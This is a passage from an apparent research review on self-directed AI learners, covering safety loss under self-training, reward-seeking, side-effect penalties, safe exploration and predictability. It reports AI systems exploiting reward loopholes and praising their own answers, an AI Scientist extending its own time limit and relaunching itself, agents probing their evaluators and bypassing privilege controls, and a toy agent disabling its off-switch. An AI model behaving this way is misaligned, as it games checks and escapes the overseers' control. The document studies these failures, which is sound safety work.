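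Zhong ran the experiment 60 times from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, and got a different result each time. Some models claimed to have feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and others wrote strings of hyphenated words. At least one learned to describe its own answer as complete, well structured and worth full marks. The starting model had always denied having feelings, but many of the trained models answered yes to almost any question, so their claims to have feelings mean little. Zhong calls this a toy project and did not test which parts of the set-up mattered. People, rather than the model, also chose the prompts. Still, the experiment shows how far a model can drift when nothing outside it determines what counts as a good answer.

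Larger tests of flawed rewards have had similar results. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models on four games with loopholes, one of which let a model evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### Measured losses of safety

A reliable checker does not prevent other kinds of damage. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after the models trained on tasks they had generated themselves. The models included Absolute Zero models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and AgentGen, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on planning tasks in environments it had designed. The researchers gave the models harmful requests or risky tasks from standard safety tests, and automatic judges decided which responses were safe.

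Every model was less safe after self-training. To see how this happened, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero themselves on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested the models every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually, and it also declined when the self-generated problems contained nothing explicitly unsafe. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before self-training.

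They also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and builds its own curriculum by identifying recent failures and practising harder tasks. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites that it had previously avoided.

An important weakness of the Absolute Zero results is that the models started as base models, which had not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. These models could still become less safe, but the results can't show whether the same process would weaken refusals that a model had already learned.

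*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) comes closest to a replication that avoids this problem. The researchers started with instruction-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models that refused 96–99% of harmful requests, and trained them for 500 steps with either Absolute Zero or EVOL-RL, another self-training method. Refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps, then settled at about 70–75%. The drop was similar across models and methods.

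It is less clear that the models lost safety because they chose their own tasks. Shao and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when nobody intends it. Comparing models before and after self-training can't show whether the cause was self-chosen tasks or further training in general. A better experiment would train matching models for just as long on problems chosen by people. If both groups lost the same amount of safety, the cause would be further training in general. Self-direction would still make the problem harder to fix, because engineers can add safety examples to a dataset they prepare, while a model that writes its own problems may never write one about refusing.

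*SEABench* (2026) compared self-evolving agents with agents that did not evolve. The evolving agents had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 in 3,435 (24%) for the others. The benchmark deliberately puts both groups under the same pressure to complete tasks and satisfy users, so these rates do not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

An agent can also become less safe without any change to the model's weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarise strategies from three rounds of software tasks, then gave it those summaries while testing it on harmful coding requests. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it completed rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the summaries as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven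 Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a similar decline in household agents whose models were also kept fixed. Those agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks before they were tested on harmful ones.

Memory can change an agent's behaviour abruptly. In Shao and colleagues' customer service simulation, an agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score collapsed. The researchers tested it on only ten queries at a time, so the exact rates are uncertain, but they could identify the event that changed its behaviour from their logs.

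### What training makes more common

An agent that selects its training experience can influence what it becomes. One reason, given in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, is that training can reward only behaviour the model tries, so exploration determines which behaviours and motivations the reward evaluates.

Several papers from late 2026 try to predict which traits will spread during reinforcement learning. They borrow from population genetics, where the Price equation describes how selection changes the average level of a trait. In its simplest form for a language model, the rule is

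change in trait = c × Cov(trait, reward)

where c depends on the speed of learning, and the covariance measures how far the trait and the reward go together. If a share p of a model's answers have the trait, and those answers earn d more on average, the covariance is p(1 − p)·d. With an advantage of 0.1, a trait found in half the answers has a covariance of 0.025. One found in 1% of answers has a covariance of about 0.001, so it spreads much more slowly at first. A trait that never appears can't spread at all.

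Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a simulation that rewarded actions for their quality and included a trait that was only correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the Price equation tracked both changes closely. An agent that chooses its own tasks could pick up an unwanted habit in the same way if the habit correlated with success on those tasks.

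*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested a related formula on real training runs. Under this formula, when the trait is the reward itself, the reward rises in proportion to σ, the standard deviation of the rewards for different answers to the same prompt. The researchers fitted one constant on a single run, then predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. They then used such predictions to reduce habits like unnecessary formatting.

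The formula can also be used to check Absolute Zero's reward. For a problem with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, σ = √(s(1 − s)), where s is the solve rate. This is zero at solve rates of 0 and 1, where the proposer also gets no reward. It is 0.43 at a solve rate of 0.25 and highest at a solve rate of 0.5. But Absolute Zero gives the proposer 0.75 for a problem with a solve rate of 0.25 and only 0.5 for one with a solve rate of 0.5. If the formula holds there, the proposer's reward favours problems somewhat harder than those on which the solver would improve fastest.

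### Variety and reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) presents a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Meinke (2026), one of the researchers behind the framework, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A model seeks reward if it reasons about what would score highly and acts on that. It hacks the reward if it scores highly by doing something its designers did not intend. A model could do either without the other. For example, it would be seeking reward without hacking if it considered cheating on a software test, decided that the grader would notice, and solved the task as intended.

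A small calculation shows why the variety of training environments could matter. Suppose a model's chance of using a strategy is proportional to e^x, where x is the strategy's score. A trick that works in only one environment starts with a score of −2 and gains 0.02 with each update there. A general strategy starts at −7 and gains only 0.01 per update, but in every environment. After 1,000 updates in a single environment, the trick has a score of 18 and the general strategy has a score of 3. If the same 1,000 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, every trick ends at 0. The general strategy still ends at 3, which makes it about 20 times as likely as any one trick.

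With these numbers, the general strategy wins once there are more than four environments. If it had started at −9, it would have needed seven. *Physics of RL* also finds, in a more detailed toy model, that greater variety can make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start.

Evidence from real models is mixed on whether reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. Each version was taught that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers favored another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.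 Neither experiment isolates the effect of variety.

Applying this prediction to self-directed learners is an inference that still needs testing. Absolute Zero's proposer must make each problem different from earlier ones. If an agent extended this search for variety from Python puzzles to web browsing, business advice and robot control, it would practise each task-specific trick less, and general strategies would gain an advantage. The designers would not have chosen that amount of variety, so the agent could increase the pressure towards reward-seeking without their intending it.

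This may not always happen, for two reasons. Variety can also favour general habits that designers want, such as reading instructions carefully and checking one's work. And self-written problems may be less varied than their number suggests. A hundred thousand Python puzzles can differ in content but share one format and one checker, so training on them may still count as a single environment under the theory.

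The harm from reward-seeking would also depend on the grader. When Python checks an exact answer, a reward-seeking model will usually do the same thing as one that tries to solve the problem. They would behave differently on a task such as business advice, where the grader could score a persuasive answer higher than a correct one. An agent that chose its own tasks might move towards those with such graders simply because it scored better on them.

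## Side effects of running experiments

Absolute Zero, the system whose language models wrote their own practice problems, rejected any program using packages that could damage the computer. Such a filter was possible because every experiment was a short Python program. A filter is much harder to write for an agent that experiments on a building, a laboratory or a company's files.

### Harm from the act and harm from the answer

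An experiment can do harm through the actions the agent takes or through the information it gains. Suppose an agent pushes a lever to see whether it lights a lamp, and the lever also closes a valve elsewhere in the building. Someone loses their water supply whether or not the lamp lights. An agent that reads an employee's private messages to learn how an office works leaves the messages unchanged, but the employee loses some privacy. *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015) called for safeguards of both kinds: risk management to keep curious machines from damaging themselves, and ethical boundaries to keep them from intruding on people's privacy.

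In a gain-of-function experiment, scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. The pathogen might escape, and the published method might help an attacker. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) cites such research as a field that already applies the precautionary principle.

Harm from the act of running an experiment and harm from its results need different protection. A sealed room or an isolated computer contains the effects of the act, but a program that searches for toxic molecules still produces a list of them, even on an isolated computer. Restricting who sees the list would protect against misuse, but restricting access to results would not undo a physical effect of an experiment, such as a closed valve. Most technical work on side effects deals with harm from the act.

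### What automated systems have done

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI released in 2024, proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. Its developers reported several side effects. It edited its own code so that it kept relaunching itself, and it filled a large amount of storage with saved files. When experiments ran past their time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. A system can do these things without intending damage. The time limit, for example, was an obstacle to finishing an experiment, and the system had permission to edit the file that contained it.

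*InfraBench* (2026) tested newer agents on maintaining computer infrastructure, which gives an agent access similar to what it would have when doing research. Reviewers screened the action logs of 515 trials and flagged 27 actions. Three were destructive file operations and two bypassed safety or privilege controls. In the other 22, the agent probed the software that was evaluating it, and 19 of those came from a single database-recovery task. Probing an evaluator can reveal how to score well without doing the task, though it may not damage anything. The review did not cover every action, so the true numbers could be higher.

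### Worlds where some mistakes are permanent

An *irreversible environment*, which researchers call non-ergodic, is one in which some mistakes cannot be undone. In an ergodic environment, an agent with a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an ergodic environment contains no real danger, because the agent can recover from every mistake.

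Some actions in software are irreversible, even though backups are common. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) divides these into actions the agent's tools cannot reverse, such as sending a message to a customer, and actions the agent had no authority to take, such as changing a system before the responsible board has approved the change. Resetting the system after an unapproved change restores the old values, but the agent has still acted without approval. *Ajar* (2026), which tests defences for software agents, grades each forbidden action by whether anyone can undo its effect and how far the effect reaches.

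Much of reinforcement-learning theory assumes that every mistake is recoverable, because little can be proved without some extra assumption. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the agent can't go back and try the other action.

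Theorists assume in several ways that an agent can recover from its mistakes. Some reset the agent to its starting point from time to time, as a video game does when the player dies. Some assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. By that last standard, an agent trapped where all its actions are equally bad performs perfectly.

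### An agent that tries everything

Cohen and colleagues asked what happens to a thorough explorer when the danger is real. They measure how well an agent is doing by its value, V, which is the average reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so V does too. An agent with policy π is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate,

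V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 with probability 1

Here h is the history so far, and V*(h) is the value of the best possible policy from that point on. A *weakly* asymptotically optimal agent only needs the average of this gap over time to fall to zero, so it can keep making detours that lose value as long as they become rare. Both standards look modest because they compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position, so even an agent in a trap can meet them.

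The theorem also assumes that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the real environment. This assumption, called No Heaven, means that the agent cannot receive near-maximal reward forever, although it may receive the maximum reward repeatedly.

From this, Cohen and colleagues prove a "Try Everything" lemma. Take any plan that a program could carry out, any number of steps, and any recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow that plan for that many steps, starting from that situation, infinitely often. The proof works by contradiction:

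1. Suppose the agent tries some one-step plan three times and never again.
2. Imagine a second world that behaves exactly like the real one until the fourth try, after which every reward is 1 for ever.
3. The agent never makes the fourth try, so both worlds look the same to it and it behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second world, a fourth try would have a value of 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin, so the gap never closes.
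5. A program could simulate the second world, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal after all.

The same reasoning works for any finite number of tries, and the proof extends it to longer plans one step at a time.

An event is *accessible infinitely often* if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with probability at least ε, for some fixed ε > 0. By the lemma, the agent carries out that plan infinitely often. The chance that the event has not happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. With ε = 0.01, it is below 1% after 500 attempts. Therefore, as the theorem states, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

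One such event is the agent's own destruction. If the agent can no longer destroy itself, Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated, because they reason that a capable agent in the real world normally has ways to do so. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital whose carers have taken away the pens. The proof also applies to events that harm others, such as the flooding of a building or the death of a bystander, as long as the agent keeps having opportunities to cause them.

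The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Either the event happens, or the opportunities stop making up a lasting share of the agent's time. BayesExp, which alternates between pursuing reward and seeking information, is in this class. Cohen and colleagues note that BayesExp and the other known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even when the No Heaven assumption fails.

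### When it is right to stop exploring

One researcher wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough up. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although he knew he might be missing out on a lot. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

A Bayesian agent, which uses its beliefs to weigh each experiment, can decide not to run it. In an example from the same paper, such an agent chooses between two actions at every step. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives no reward before some unknown step i, and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i, so 1/4 to step 0 and 1/12 to step 1. It discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9.

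If it never tries action 1, its value is 0.5. If it tries action 1 once at step 0 and then keeps whichever action looks better, its value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so it should explore. Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most

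(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The agent stops exploring for good.

The agent could be wrong about action 1. If action 1 starts giving reward at step 1,000, the agent will never find out, so it is not asymptotically optimal. Stopping is still the right decision given its beliefs. A failed try in this example loses only half a unit of reward, and the case for stopping is stronger when a failed try could be fatal.

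### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies to agents that are guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal, and developers don't have to build agents with that guarantee. Engineers usually stop training at some point, and the agent they deploy may never explore again. Even an agent that keeps learning can ignore far-fetched possibilities, such as a world that turns into paradise on the fourth jump from a roof. The theorem also doesn't limit how long an asymptotically optimal agent can run safely before its fatal experiment, which might be a thousand years.

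"Inaccessible" also covers some good outcomes. Suppose a robot's first attempt at a dangerous manoeuvre carries a 1% risk of destroying it, and engineers then halve the risk before each new attempt. The total risk over unlimited attempts is below 2%. If nothing else can destroy the robot, its destruction counts as inaccessible, because the risk eventually falls below any fixed ε. Few people would call the robot incapacitated, though.

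The theorem rules out any algorithm, however clever, that learns to act optimally in every possible world while avoiding permanent damage in a dangerous one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that researchers need a different goal for safe exploration.

Ordinary curious agents, which have no such guarantee, can also die while exploring. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, put simple agents in a grid containing deadly lava and slippery ice on which movements had random results. They ran each agent five times, for 10,000 steps per run. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but it often slid into the lava while learning how the ice behaved. Estimating the odds of a random outcome takes many tries, and each try was dangerous. The agent rewarded for empowerment never left its starting place and never died. Adding the two rewards together gave the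 best ratio of discoveries to deaths. Death only ended an episode, so the curious agent could start again. Without restarts, its first slide into the lava would have ended its exploration.

### Penalties for side effects

A designer can't list everything an agent should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a general penalty. In plainer notation, the agent's reward becomes

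r = r_task − λ·d(s; s′)

where s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how much worse s is than s′, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If an agent is crossing a room with a vase on the shortest path, the penalty should outweigh the few seconds it would save by walking through the vase. If its task is to make an omelette, the penalty should not outweigh the reward for breaking eggs.

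The choice of baseline matters more than one might expect.

| Baseline | What it compares the world with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world before the agent began | The agent may stop a diner from eating sushi, because eaten sushi is an irreversible change |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | An agent paid to save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt may collect its reward and put the vase back |
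| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | It misses harm that doing nothing would also cause |

The last problem arises when an agent drives a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car, so the agent could spill coffee on the seats without penalty, because a crash is worse. Krakovna and colleagues still prefer this baseline because it avoids the other two problems.

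Their measure of damage, *relative reachability*, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state x:

d = (1/N) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

N is the number of states. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already in x, smaller the more steps it needs to get there from s, and 0 if it can't get there. In one small grid, the agent's shortest path to its goal pushed a box into a corner where nobody could get it out. The agent took that path when it had no penalty, but with relative reachability it took a slightly longer one that left the box movable.

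Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this idea as *attainable utility preservation*. Their agent has a set of extra reward functions, which it does not pursue but uses to measure its options. The penalty for an action a is

penalty = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

where Q_i is the total reward the agent could go on to collect under the ith extra function. An action that leaves all these totals as they would have been costs nothing. Breaking a valuable machine lowers many of them. The penalty also counts increases, which discourages an agent from gaining power by, for example, disabling its off-switch. The simplest version of the agent disabled the switch anyway, because the benefit came too many steps later for the penalty to register it.

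The extra functions can be random. Five random functions were enough to prevent side effects in one of the grids, which suggests that the same kinds of damage interfere with most goals. The designer therefore doesn't have to know the right goal to protect the agent's ability to pursue it later.

Neither method prevents damage during training. Krakovna and colleagues' agent began by acting entirely at random and became steadily less random over 9,000 episodes, while Turner and colleagues' agent acted at random for its first 4,000 episodes. The vases and boxes in a simulated grid are back in place for the next episode. Turner and colleagues say they are concerned with the consequences of the final policy, though they think their approach should be compatible with methods that make training safe.

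### A vase worth breaking

A curiosity reward can encourage actions that these penalties discourage. Suppose a robot's room contains a vase that will make either a high or a low note when it shatters, and the robot assigns equal probability to each. Breaking the vase would give the robot exactly 1 bit of information. It would also make every state with an intact vase unreachable. These are half of all possible states, so d = 1/2 under undiscounted relative reachability with the stepwise baseline.

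With λ = 1 and a curiosity reward of β per bit, the robot breaks the vase if β is greater than 0.5. With β = 0.1, it leaves the vase alone. Preventing the damage seems to require only choosing the weights well.

Suppose the room instead holds twenty such vases, each with its own unknown note. Breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable and costs 1/2. Breaking the second removes half of the remaining states and costs 1/4, the third costs 1/8, and so on. The total penalty stays below 1, but the twenty notes are worth 20 × 0.1 = 2. If discounting is negligible, the robot that spared a single vase will smash all twenty. To prevent this, the designer would need a λ of about 2, and to choose it would have to know roughly how much there was to learn in the room.

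Raising the penalty too far can stop an agent from finishing its task. In Turner and colleagues' grids, reaching the goal ended the episode and removed every other option, so an agent with a penalty weight above 1 never reached the goal.

A well-designed curiosity reward fades as the agent learns, but it can fade too late to prevent damage. An agent rewarded for information gain loses interest in a lever after a few pushes, but would lose interest in a vase only after breaking it to hear the sound. A penalty for irreversible actions has a similar problem if the agent must learn from its own experience which actions are irreversible. A robot that has never seen anything shatter has no reason to expect that a broken vase stays broken, so the penalty can deter it only from breaking a second one.

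### Exploring through a mentor

A robot could avoid this by learning from someone who already knows about vases. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that side-effect methods usually compare an agent with one that does nothing, while a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy compares it with one that always hands control to a human.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that usually takes whatever action its beliefs favour but lets a mentor choose the action when it explores. The probability that it defers to the mentor depends on how much information it expects to gain, about both the world and the mentor's behaviour, by watching the mentor for various lengths of time.

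They prove two things about Mentee, provided that it discounts the future steadily and that the truth about the world and the mentor is among its hypotheses:

- The probability that it defers falls to zero. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and if it kept deferring at some minimum rate for ever, it would gain infinite information.
- In the long run, its value is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position, and it may be higher.

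In a test, Mentee moved around a grid of 100 cells, where each cell had a one-in-five chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward on average than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 7% of steps.

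Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor's actions, but even with these guarantees, Mentee can still enter a trap while acting on a mistaken belief. An agent already in a trap also satisfies the second guarantee, because that guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's own position, and the mentor could do no better there.

Plaut and colleagues close the second gap by starting the agent and the mentor from the same place and comparing the rewards each collects. Their agent asks for help whenever its situation is too unlike those it has asked about before. They prove that its average shortfall per step and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero, even when mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent.

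The proof assumes that similar situations call for similar actions and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which remains an open problem. Progress can also be very slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on questions in T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the limit is about 530,000 questions for n = 10 and a million steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that some initial data could greatly reduce the need for help.

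Any mentor also has to be competent at the task and available when the agent asks for help. A surgeon can guide a surgical robot, but it is less clear who could guide a research agent, which is meant to run experiments that no person has done.

### Constraints and simulations

Another approach, *safe exploration*, limits harm instead of penalizing it. As *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines it, every policy the agent uses while learning must be safe, not just the final one. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that machine-learning methods typically guarantee safety only after training converges, while methods that guarantee it at every step can be slow or overcautious.

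In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) combine a curiosity reward with a safety guarantee that holds throughout learning. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy already known to be safe. Before each new action, it adds the harm done so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking the action and then reverting to the cautious policy. It takes the action only if the total is within a fixed limit. If the limit is 10 and the harm so far is 4, then without discounting it would take an action with an estimate of 5 but not one with an estimate of 7.

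The agent does its riskier exploring in a learned simulation, where it earns a curiosity reward for trying actions whose outcomes its world model predicts with low confidence. A simulated run ends when the real agent would have to revert to the cautious policy. Because the budget is separate from the reward, a larger curiosity reward can't justify exceeding it, unlike in the vase example.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, SOOPER stays within its safety limit with high probability in every episode. They tested it on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car learned to get about twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the limit throughout.

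The algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires a plan to be safe under several plausible world models at once. It explores by limiting the model's uncertainty instead of adding a reward bonus for it. In *Guardian* (2025), the agent can choose only among the actions that a fixed external rule permits in each state.

All of these methods need someone to specify the harm in advance. The race car's limit covered the tyres, so it would not have protected a vase that nobody had mentioned. Penalties such as relative reachability are meant to cover harms that nobody listed, but on their own they don't make training safe. SOOPER's budget also limits the expected total harm, which works better for minor damage such as scratches than for the loss of a single irreplaceable object. SOOPER also needs resets between episodes, and Wendl and colleagues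 name learning without resets as an unsolved problem.

Running experiments only in simulation avoids physical damage, but the agent can learn only about what the simulation contains. If the engineers left out the pipe between lever B and the valve, simulated pushes of the lever would never reveal it. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations its training did not include. These situations are likely to be the most informative for a research agent, since there is little reason to run an experiment whose outcome a simulator can already predict.

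### Predicting without acting

Bengio and colleagues propose *Scientist AI*, a system that would have knowledge without being an agent. Its world model would generate theories to explain the available data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Both would include uncertainty estimates in their outputs. The system would have no goals in the world, and its training objective would not depend on what happened there.

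Bengio and colleagues argue that the Scientist AI could still design experiments using only its probabilities. The expected information gain that Cook and colleagues used to score children's tests of beads requires only a probability for each hypothesis and each outcome. The Scientist AI could estimate that breaking the vase would yield 1 bit of information and would almost certainly be irreversible. A person would then decide whether the information justified breaking it.

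The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other agents. Before an agent acted, it would estimate the probability of various harms and block the action if the risk was above a limit that people had set. A side-effect penalty does not help a curious agent foresee that it will break its first vase. The guardrail would partly fill this gap if the Scientist AI had already learned about vases from other data.

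The proposal is a research plan, and its parts might not work as intended. The guardrail's estimates would be least certain for actions unlike anything in its data, which are the ones a curious agent would be most likely to try. The agent would learn little if the guardrail blocked all of these actions, but the guardrail would offer little protection if it allowed them. People would also have to choose which harms the guardrail should check for. And if a laboratory let its machines run every experiment the system ranked highly, without a person checking each one, the system and the machines together would again be a self-directed learner.

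Removing the agent also doesn't prevent harm from the answers a system finds. A system that never handled a pathogen could still use published data to work out which changes would make the pathogen spread faster.

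## How predictable a self-directed learner is

A designer who wants to prevent harmful experiments has to forecast what an agent will try and what it will be able to do after months of learning. Such forecasts can be difficult. In a 2026 experiment, identical copies of one agent learned quite different things from the same surroundings. Some researchers go further and argue that forecasts must fail for any system that keeps producing new things, but their argument is weaker than it first looks.

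### Who predicts what

Whether an agent is predictable depends on who is predicting and what they are trying to predict. Suppose an agent that seeks information gain starts at the box with three levers. The agent's designer knows its reward, its starting beliefs and how the levers work.

| What to predict | The designer's forecast |
|---|---|
| Single actions | Poor, if the agent chooses at random between equally informative pushes |
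| Kinds of activity | Good: it will push levers while it is uncertain about them, then stop |
| Future skills | Good: it will be able to light lamp B at will, but never lamp C |
| Goals | Good, as long as the agent really pursues the reward the designer wrote |

A visitor who knew nothing about the reward would do worse on all four at first, and better after watching for a while.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats predictability as closely tied to safety and alignment but separate from them. For example, a robot that breaks a vase at nine every morning is predictable but harmful, while a robot that draws a different picture every morning is harmless even though nobody can predict the picture.

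### Open-endedness

The argument that forecasts must fail relies on a definition from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024). A system is *open-ended* for an observer if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. Artifacts could be aircraft designs, research papers or successive versions of an agent's policy.

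Suppose the observer has seen the first t artifacts and uses them to predict a later one, number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the expected error of that prediction. The two conditions are:

- *Novelty*: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- *Learnability*: for every T and every t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Novelty means that an observer who stops learning will always meet something later that is even harder to predict. The word has a different sense in "novelty reward". Learnability means that seeing more of the earlier artifacts always improves the observer's predictions.

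Requiring both novelty and learnability excludes noise. Once an observer knows that lamp C is random, the expected error stays the same for every later push, so the lamp is not novel. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of noise stays novel, but the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so it is not learnable.

Whether a system counts as open-ended under this definition also depends on the observer. In Hughes and colleagues' example, a system that designs aircraft is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering. A mouse could not learn from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might find nothing new in them. Observers also choose which features they try to predict. An agent could therefore be open-ended for someone who predicts the shapes it builds, but not for someone who predicts only whether it leaves the room.

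Few artificial systems meet both conditions for long. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training. A self-directed learner doesn't have to be open-ended. The agent at the lever box, for example, runs out of things to learn.

### The argument from novelty

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the definition to argue that open-ended AI is inherently unpredictable, and that this limits anyone's ability to foresee harm. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

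1. By the novelty condition, whatever an observer knows at time t, the system will later produce things that this observer predicts less well.
2. Some of those things could be harmful, such as a discovery that makes a dangerous biological agent possible.
3. At time t, it is therefore hard to judge whether the system's later products will be safe.

The first step follows from the definition if it refers to expected error. Sheth and colleagues restate it in terms of the average probability the observer gives to what happens, and that version doesn't quite follow. Suppose an observer always gives one artifact a probability of 0.5, and gives another 0.99 half the time and 0.05 the other half. The second has a higher expected error (2.2 bits against 1) but also a slightly higher average probability (0.52 against 0.5). Keeping the claim in terms of expected error fixes this.

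A larger problem is that the first step concerns an observer who stops learning at time t. By the learnability condition, an observer who keeps watching will predict any given artifact better than one who stopped. But the two conditions don't determine whether the observer who keeps watching will keep up with the system over time. Each formula in the table satisfies both conditions. In the table, one observer stopped learning after artifact 10, and the other has seen every artifact before the one being predicted.

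| Expected error ℓ(t, T) | Stopped at 10: error on artifacts 20 and 100 | Up to date: error on artifacts 20 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| T − t | 10 and 90 | 1 and 1 |
| 2T − t | 30 and 190 | 21 and 101 |
| 1 − t/T | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.05 and 0.01 |

The error of the observer who stopped learning grows over time in all three cases, although in the last one it never exceeds 1. The up-to-date observer's error stays constant in the first case, grows in the second and shrinks in the third. An open-ended system could therefore become easier to predict one step ahead, even if its distant future remained hard to predict.

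Unpredictable things also aren't necessarily dangerous. Sheth and colleagues define the risk of a future artifact as the harm the observer expects from it, and call the artifact acceptably safe if that risk is below some limit. A safety certificate fails over time if one artifact is within the limit but a later one exceeds it. They define alignment similarly and acknowledge that it does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. For example, an amateur can't predict the moves of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, but can predict that it will place stones on a board and probably win. A designer who limits what an agent's actions can affect may be able to rule out many kinds of harm without predicting the actions.

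Sheth and colleagues also cite a reported incident in which an agent built with the OpenClaw software began deleting a user's emails because it had lost an instruction to ask for confirmation. The software had dropped the instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation. The user did not expect the deletions, but the agent had not invented anything new.

The argument works best against fixed observers, such as a list of forbidden actions or a monitor that engineers train once and never update. It would also apply to people if a system's products became too complicated for them to learn from. Hughes and colleagues point out that the system would then no longer be open-ended for human observers, who could no longer supervise it properly.

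### Creativity against control

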